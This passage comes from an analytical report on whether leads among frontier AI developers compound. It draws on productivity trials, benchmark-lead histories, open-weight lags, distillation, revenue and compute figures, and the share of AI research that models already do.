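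All of this depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. They did not test changes in data or anything introduced after 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the statistical study that produced the 22,000 figure, also tested whether newer methods scale better and found the effect negligible in its data. That study used published results from many models, which differ in more than their algorithms, so the controlled comparison is probably better evidence that the effect exists, though the size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain.

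### Timing people with and without AI

Advances in AI can speed up further AI research only if they make researchers more productive, and the most careful test of this on real programming work at first found that AI made programmers less productive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, random assignment determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

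The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The programmers knew their projects unusually well, and those projects had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down other kinds of work.

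METR's second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% for the new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the most enthusiastic users of AI did not take part. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

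*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing people and tasks. Using assumptions that deliberately favour large benefits, it estimates a speed-up of 20%. Even this is far smaller than the gains people report for themselves. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group.

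The difference between perceived and measured speed matters for models of AI research. In the first trial, programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the software feedback loop depends on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If that was too high by the same factor, the true figure would be 2.7, and each point of model improvement would raise research productivity by about 6% instead of 9%. Both are below the 15% the loop needs to sustain itself. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people using much better models a year later.

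METR's trials measure how much AI helps programmers, but they don't show how much a developer gains from being ahead, because anyone could buy the tools the programmers used. A tool that speeds up every AI developer by 20% doesn't change which one is ahead. For a lead to compound, the leader's own model must be more useful in research than anything its followers can buy or copy. A direct test would randomly assign the same researchers to the leader's newest model or the follower's, and nobody has published one.

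### What agents can do by themselves

The closest thing to such a comparison is a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

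Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was and shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative. The result improved about 17-fold in eleven months, so a developer with last year's model would be at a severe disadvantage on this task. This is evidence for compounding, because the newest model is much better at a task that helps to build the next one. But two data points can't show whether the improvement was steady or sudden, and the test comes from a company with an interest in the result.

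Claude agents, which can plan and run long series of experiments on their own, have also worked on a less routine problem in AI safety, how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

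Both tasks gave the agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research questions that came with no such number. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

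The agents searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering except for one technical fault, in the software connecting the model to its tools, which a person had to fix. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their own collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

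The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, and both reviewers rejected them without hesitation. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used its whole budget in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same way.

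Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the work with newer models, and their result could quickly go out of date at the current pace of AI progress.

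How much the failure matters depends on what kind of work drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which its models already do well. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since one new design contributed far more to training efficiency than all the small refinements they tested. Both views could be right for different periods. A leader whose agents are excellent engineers could compound its advantage for years between major discoveries, then lose it to whoever makes the next one.

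Early signs suggest that the models' judgement is improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's own choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. With so few cases, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

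### From one task to the whole process

A model that makes one task 52 times faster doesn't make research 52 times faster, for the same reason that a 100-fold saving on half of the training process only halved the total in Cunningham and colleagues' example. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a task takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

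1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Anthropic has run into this limit itself. As its staff and models produced more code, the people who review the code became the new bottleneck.

The same formula shows how much a leader gains from a better model. In the table, the follower gets a 3-fold speed-up on every task that AI can do, and the leader gets a 52-fold one. These figures are the two results of Anthropic's test, used purely as an illustration.

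| Share of the original work that AI does | Follower's total speed-up | Leader's total speed-up | Leader's speed relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 34 | 12 |
| 100% | 3 | 52 | 17 |

A much better model makes the leader only about 30% faster than its rival while people still do half the work, but 12 times faster once they do only 1% of it. The share of work that AI does could rise smoothly through all these rows, with no sudden new ability, and the value of being ahead would still rise sharply near the end. An observer might see weak compounding for years and then something that looked very much like a threshold.

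The table probably understates the leader's advantage in one respect, since a weaker model would also do a smaller share of the work. But it leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, which faster coding doesn't reduce. It also treats tasks as interchangeable, so that finishing 90% of them saves up to 90% of the time. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment finished all the engineering but produced nothing the original authors would accept. If the remaining work is deciding which experiments are worth running, agents that speed up the engineering may mostly produce bad papers faster.

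## Measured gaps between developers since 2023

Public release dates and test scores show which frontier developer was ahead and when. If one developer crossed an important threshold and the others couldn't follow, it would jump ahead and lead alone for a long time. If advantages compounded, the same developer would stay in front and the gap would widen each year. If diffusion outweighed both, leads would be small and the leader would change often.

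These patterns are hard to tell apart over a few years. When all developers cross a threshold within months of each other, one leads briefly and then the race is close again. Slow compounding may not show up, since a gap with k = 0.1 grows by only 35% in three years.

### Who has led, and for how long

The most useful measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which Cunningham and colleagues used. In mid-2026 Epoch, a research organisation that collects data on AI, used results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, to score 168 models released since the start of 2023. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is set so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

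Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a lead of 4.5 points is roughly equivalent to a twofold lead in algorithmic efficiency, and a lead of 9 points to a fourfold one. A difference in points therefore behaves like the logarithmic gap G.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it at the end of February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. None led for 100 days, though OpenAI's o1 led for 98.

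The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but a leading model often lost its place to another from the same company. OpenAI led for 194 days, first with o1-mini from September 2024 and then with o1, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it in March 2025. OpenAI retook the lead three weeks later with o3 and, by Epoch's scores, kept it for seven months with four successive models, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Each of these two runs lasted about four times as long as the median model's time in the lead.

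The first run also followed the closest thing in the record to a threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. OpenAI led for half a year, but other developers soon had their own reasoning models and began to improve at the faster pace too. OpenAI's quick return to the lead suggests that it had some lasting advantage. Compounding would also require that advantage to grow, but OpenAI lost the lead again in November.

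In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Both companies released successors in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two as the top models on Epoch's index.

Other rankings that month also put the companies close together but disagreed about the order, partly because they measured different things. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2026) then placed GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work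 but found it weak at software engineering. Going into December 2026, no developer led every ranking.

### From points to days

Dividing a gap in points by the annual rate of progress gives the lag in years. Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points in September, and the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so the lag was 2 ÷ 14 = 0.14 years, or about 52 days. A 2-point gap corresponds to an efficiency ratio of about 1.36. In another edition of the index, the two models score 167 and 165, which gives the same lag.

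A gap of 2 points is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 158 to 169, and the frontier takes more than nine months to advance that far. The order of the models is probably more certain than the interval suggests, because Epoch says its scores rarely shift enough to change the rankings much. But Epoch counts even the smallest increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

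Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds models and benchmarks, which can erase a small lead. ProPakistani reported in June that Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's later table scores Fable 5 at 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, so by the revised scores Fable 5 never led.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows how long only the few companies with closed models have an ability. Epoch estimated this lag at four months in May 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated it at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

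Epoch's scores also allow a rough check on whether the lag is growing. For each of five strong open-weight models, the table lists the first closed model that had scored at least as high. The last column gives the gap between the open-weight model's score and that of the best closed model on the day the open-weight model came out.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to match it | Lag in months | Gap in points |
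|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1, December 2024 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 | Over 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 | 8.6 |

The lag moves around without a clear trend. The gap looks more like compounding, since it rose from 5.1 to 8.6 points in just over a year, which would make k about 0.5. But it shrank slightly from December 2025 to April 2026, which would make k about −0.1. Much of this variation depends on when models are released. Kimi K2.6 came out 6.5 points behind the frontier, and the gap became 9.9 three days later when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. With five models and error margins of several points on each, we can't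 tell whether k is positive.

Epoch AI found that the frontier's rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, so the same lag in time is now a larger gap in capability. A seven-month lag equals about 4 points when the frontier advances 7 points a year, and about 8 points when it advances 14 points a year.

All five models in the table are Chinese, so the open-weight lag is hard to separate from the lag between countries. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening, though this can't be confirmed or ruled out from benchmark scores.

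### An ability that stayed exclusive for weeks

An average over 50 benchmarks could hide a sudden advantage in one important ability. The clearest candidate for such an advantage in 2026 comes from a UK AI Security Institute test in which a model attacks a simulated network in 32 steps. No model had completed all 32 steps until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was reported to have also succeeded in 3 of 10.

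Anthropic's model was therefore the only one known to have the ability, for a few weeks at most. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so the real gap was probably shorter than the gap between the two reports. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But these dates show when outsiders learned of the ability, and either company may have had it internally for some time before.

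As with the 50-step task, scoring may explain part of the jump. By the same arithmetic, a model that gets 90% of the steps right completes all 32 about 3% of the time and will usually fail all of ten attempts, while a model that gets 96.3% right completes all 32 steps 30% of the time.

Ten attempts are also too few to show that the two models were equally good, because 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The case is still evidence against a long exclusive lead, since a second developer had acquired the ability within weeks. Developers of open-weight models might take longer. If the Institute's figure of four to seven months for their usual lag applied to this test, the first of them would have finished it between August and November 2026.

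### How followers catch up

The lags would be easier to extrapolate if we knew what keeps them short. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute can compete by learning from them. Several Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

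Followers can read published research, and they can also learn a lot from knowing that something works. A developer that sells a product reveals at least that the product is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners took seriously as a goal once someone had run it.

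Even a follower that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would need a training run of perhaps three months to match it, and the frontier moves by 3.5 points in that time. A lag of four to seven months therefore leaves a follower that starts from nothing only one to four months to work out what the leader did, so copying alone is unlikely to make the lag much shorter.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, but not always to a developer that is behind. Some have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, while others move to the companies with the most chips and money. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Large developers also read smaller ones' papers, so sharing ideas openly helps both. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than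 on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything that mattered.

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because only they have a stronger model to learn from. Epoch gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs DeepSeek used to train smaller models.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
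| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of the mathematical skill but scored little above the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions. A follower can therefore copy a narrow skill very cheaply and seem closer on some benchmarks than it is in general.

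Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but it would have little reason to complain if distillation didn't help its rivals.

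Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one. If it made up for a factor of 4, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would effectively be short by a factor of 2.5. The follower would still have to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because copying the leader's outputs can't fully replace it. The leader could also cut off access to those outputs by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers.

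Theft could in principle shorten a lag more than anything else, because a developer with a copy of the leader's parameters would have the same model without training it. It would still need chips to run the model and might not know how to build the next one. There is no public measurement of how much theft has helped followers. If the security experts Kokotajlo cites are right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated the big American developers, theft may already have contributed to the short lags.

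Epoch concludes that a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't stay at the frontier, and it doesn't expect the gap between the United States and China to narrow much in the next two or three years. It also expects developers with more chips to be able to run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### The models nobody outside has seen

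Release dates are a poor guide to what developers are using internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a rare inside view, based on staff interviews and unpublished data that METR examined over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models. One had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

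The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the second of these became Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released it in November, between about six weeks and three months after training. That delay is about as long as OpenAI's 52-day public lead in September. The public lag is accurate if every developer waits equally long before releasing a model, but if one waits two months longer than another, the public ranking could have the wrong company in front. Nobody outside the companies has compared their delays.

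The released version can also be weaker than the one its developer uses. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards in the public Fable 5 sent about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the score partly measured the older model. Outsiders couldn't independently test the less restricted Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

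Counting unreleased models can change the apparent trend as well as the ranking of developers. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could still fit one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. A lead that compounds inside a company could therefore look to outsiders like a single threshold crossing, or like nothing unusual.

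METR's readers can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, likewise said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap. If he is right, Anthropic has an advantage that hasn't yet spread to its rivals. But he can't know everything they have found, and they may be hiding the same methods.

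Benchmarks with a ceiling can also hide a gap between released models. Epoch's index partly avoids this problem by adding new benchmarks, but a model with a high score may still be unable to do a job. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the top two models on the index, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence of which developer gets more useful research from its models.

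The short lags since 2023 also come from years when people did most of the research. Some parts of a lag, such as training a model or building a data centre, may not get shorter when AI speeds up the leader's research. If the frontier's pace rose fourfold to 56 points a year and Chinese developers stayed seven months behind, the gap would be about 33 points, roughly the difference between the GPT-4o of November 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

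## What developers' own figures show about compounding

A lead compounds only if being ahead gives a developer something that speeds up its next advance. The most likely candidates are revenue, computing power, customer data, and AI that does AI research. Companies have disclosed some figures on most of these, but many of the figures have had no outside audit, and some come from companies that were trying to sell shares at the time. Still, the figures bear directly on whether leaders are pulling away from followers or all developers are growing at similar rates.

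### Why size should help

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why economists would expect AI to favour large companies. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so AI has economies of scale, meaning that the average cost falls as the number of customers rises. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and $50 a year to run for each customer, a company with 100 million customers spends $150 per customer in the first year, while a rival with 50 million spends $250. AI also has economies of scope, because the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice. A company that has already paid for the model can enter another market for the much smaller cost of adapting it.

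As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

They circulated a first draft in September 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By the time they revised it in November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LM Arena. *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, gives a figure of 14 companies for October 2024. OpenAI's best model was still first, but its rating implied that users would prefer its answer to the second-placed model's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

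The 16 laboratories had caught up with a model from March 2023, but OpenAI had released better ones since. The laboratories' success shows how quickly a particular level of ability spreads. The close ratings at the top are better evidence that OpenAI's lead had shrunk.

Revenue spread among developers more slowly than ability did. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products and the Microsoft products that used its models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google DeepMind accounted for 7%. Korinek and Vipra also point out that digital platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before the one or few surviving companies began to earn monopoly profits. A close race among AI developers in 2024 therefore didn't rule out a dominant company later.

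### Revenue changed hands

Higher revenue was not enough to make OpenAI's lead over Anthropic compound. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $1 billion at the start of 2025, and its totals for the two companies imply about $6 billion for OpenAI. A year later Anthropic had reached $9 billion and OpenAI about $21 billion. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic was reportedly at $65 billion, while OpenAI was a little above $40 billion in August.

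During 2025 OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank from sixfold to about 2.3-fold, which corresponds to a k of about −0.75. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. No constant k can describe that change, because a gap that changes only in proportion to its own size never changes sign, so something other than the gap must have let Anthropic overtake. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

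Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a Russian retelling of an article in The Economist, credits OpenAI with winning the first round of competition, when developers mainly sold chatbots, and Anthropic with winning the second, when programming agents became the main source of revenue. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, came out in early 2025 and grew rapidly in 2026.

Anthropic's new lead could still compound. The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue in 2026, using OpenAI's quarterly figures from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* and the revenue and growth rates Anthropic reported to investors.

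| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue as a multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 0.83 |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | 1.72 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 1.70 |

Anthropic's lead opened in a single quarter and then stopped growing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Anthropic's growth slowed from over 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. This shows how quickly a competitor can respond, but one quarter isn't enough to establish that the lead has stopped compounding.

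The companies also count revenue differently. According to Financial Express's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, Anthropic counts the full price of certain sales through cloud companies and treats the cloud company's share as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but the cloud companies' share would have to be about 41% of Anthropic's revenue to erase that lead in the third quarter. If the share stayed roughly constant, the accounting difference would have little effect on the trend.

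OpenAI's figures need more caution because they mostly reach the public through unnamed people who have seen what the company tells investors. Since September, some accounts have put its run rate near $70 billion. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) still used about $70 billion in late November, against $81 billion for Anthropic. But according to Financial Express, Reuters reported in October that OpenAI was giving investors a run rate of $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The lower figure fits the quarterly results much better. A company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, growing 50% a quarter, has a run rate of about $45 billion in the last month of that quarter, and another quarter at that pace would take it to about $68 billion. Anthropic is therefore probably still ahead on revenue in December 2026, but by less than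 in the summer.

Both companies have grown far more than the gap between them. You and Bye find that their combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026. OpenAI almost tripled its quarterly revenue in the year it lost first place.

Forecasters don't expect Anthropic to pull away either. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank for Anthropic's share sale, expects the company to earn $53 billion in 2026, about 1.5 times OpenAI's expected $35 billion. Goldman forecasts $636 billion for Anthropic in 2030, 1.4 times the $446 billion OpenAI has told investors to expect. William Blair, a bank with no part in the sale, forecasts $414 billion for Anthropic, which would put OpenAI slightly ahead.

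### Investors, chips and promises

A revenue lead matters for compounding mainly because it pays for more computing power, but companies that are behind can get money elsewhere. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic lost only $567 million. OpenAI still kept raising money, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that an AI company could operate for years on outside money, and OpenAI is doing this on a scale that few people expected then.

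Anthropic relies on investors too. It expected to raise about $85 billion from its stock market listing in November and a private sale of shares, two and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. If investors strongly favoured the developer they expected to lead, their money would let it buy chips long before its lead earned any profit, which would help it compound its advantage. So far investors have hedged, valuing Anthropic at up to $1.4 trillion when it listed, only 12% more than OpenAI, although its revenue was 70% higher. Estimates of its value after trading began range from Parekh's $1.2 trillion to Asianet Newsable's $1.8 trillion. Even the higher figure exceeds OpenAI's value by less than 70%.

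The buyers in the private sale included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Several of them supply AI developers with chips or cloud services, so part of the leader's gains will go to companies that also sell to its rivals, as one would expect from Hanson's argument about suppliers.

Public figures on computing power mostly concern future purchases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Parekh compares a slightly lower total of $895 billion with $750 billion for OpenAI, a ratio of about 1.2. These commitments cover many years, so they don't show who has more chips running now. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's first investors, argues that its spending on compute and its own chip designs give it lower costs. He also says the number of tokens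 customers use is a better measure than revenue, because OpenAI charges less per token. He has an obvious interest in this view, but a price cut can raise usage while lowering revenue.

Commitments this large can also hurt the leading developer. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its total by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. Its revenue run rate in October was $81 billion. If growth stalled, the company would owe more for computing than it earned, and a competitor with smaller commitments would be in a stronger position.

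The difference is much larger further down the ranking. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, which implies that the leaders can run many experiments these followers can't afford. Access to compute also helps with recruiting, according to Korinek and Vipra, because researchers want to work where they can build the best models, and newcomers often have to pay extra to attract them. A lead over small developers could plausibly compound in these ways. However, a single year's ratio doesn't show whether the lead is growing, and xAI's quick rise suggests that a newcomer with enough money can overcome these disadvantages.

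### What customers add

When people use a model, their questions and corrections can become training data for the next one. A better model would then attract more users, who would supply more data. Korinek and Vipra accept that this loop matters but say user data isn't the main source of quality improvements. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can favour the follower if the benefit of more data falls quickly enough.

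Suppose a model's error rate on some task is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of useful examples. The leader has a million examples and the follower has 100,000. If each collects another 100,000, the follower's error rate falls by 29% and the leader's by only 5%. If they instead collect examples in proportion to their customers, and the leader gets another million while the follower gets 100,000, both error rates fall by 29% and the ratio between them stays the same. That ratio would widen only if the leader's share of customers kept growing.

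ChatGPT provides a rough test of whether data from ordinary conversations gives a developer a large and growing advantage. No rival chatbot has matched its popularity since it came out in 2022, so such an advantage should have made OpenAI very hard to catch, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue. The data loop could still explain this if programmers' corrections are far more useful than ordinary chats and Claude Code gave Anthropic a great many of them. But the revenue figures are equally compatible with the simpler explanation that Anthropic built a better programming tool, and neither company's accounts show how much customers' data improved a later model.

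Some of the most useful data also comes from outside the AI business. Google can train on YouTube and xAI on posts from X. These advantages come from owning a popular website, so a company can have them even if its models are behind its competitors'.

User inertia could also protect a lead, and Korinek and Vipra expected it to make a dominant company much harder to dislodge. Anthropic's customers have less reason to stay than subscribers would, because 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use. Much of the revenue comes from a few large companies and their heaviest users, who are almost always software engineers. One investor in Anthropic described this distribution to The Economist as an extreme power law. Many of these users have begun switching to cheaper models, and OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter after it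 offered discounts.

### How much research AI does

If AI speeds up research, a developer with a better internal model should improve faster than its rivals. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop and warn that it could let the leading laboratory pull further ahead, unless progress becomes difficult too quickly. Their main example at the time was that AI produced over a quarter of Google's new code.

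According to an index Anthropic now publishes, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a bias in those models could affect both the work and the rating.

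Even if the ratings are right, Amdahl's law limits the gain. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole process would become at most 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from helping people with the other 74%. The rapid rise in Claude's share matters more than its present level. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. A few months of data can't establish that this will happen, especially since the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

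Other developers report similar progress. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", the Los Angeles Times reports. People direct the intern and give it clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. Musk said in March that each Grok model helps to build the next and that xAI might fully automate the process by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. The companies define their terms differently, so their claims can't be ranked. Anthropic has encouraged its competitors to publish measures like its own, which would make a comparison possible.

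John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, takes a less dramatic view. He points out that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said experiments in which models trained and improved new AI systems had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

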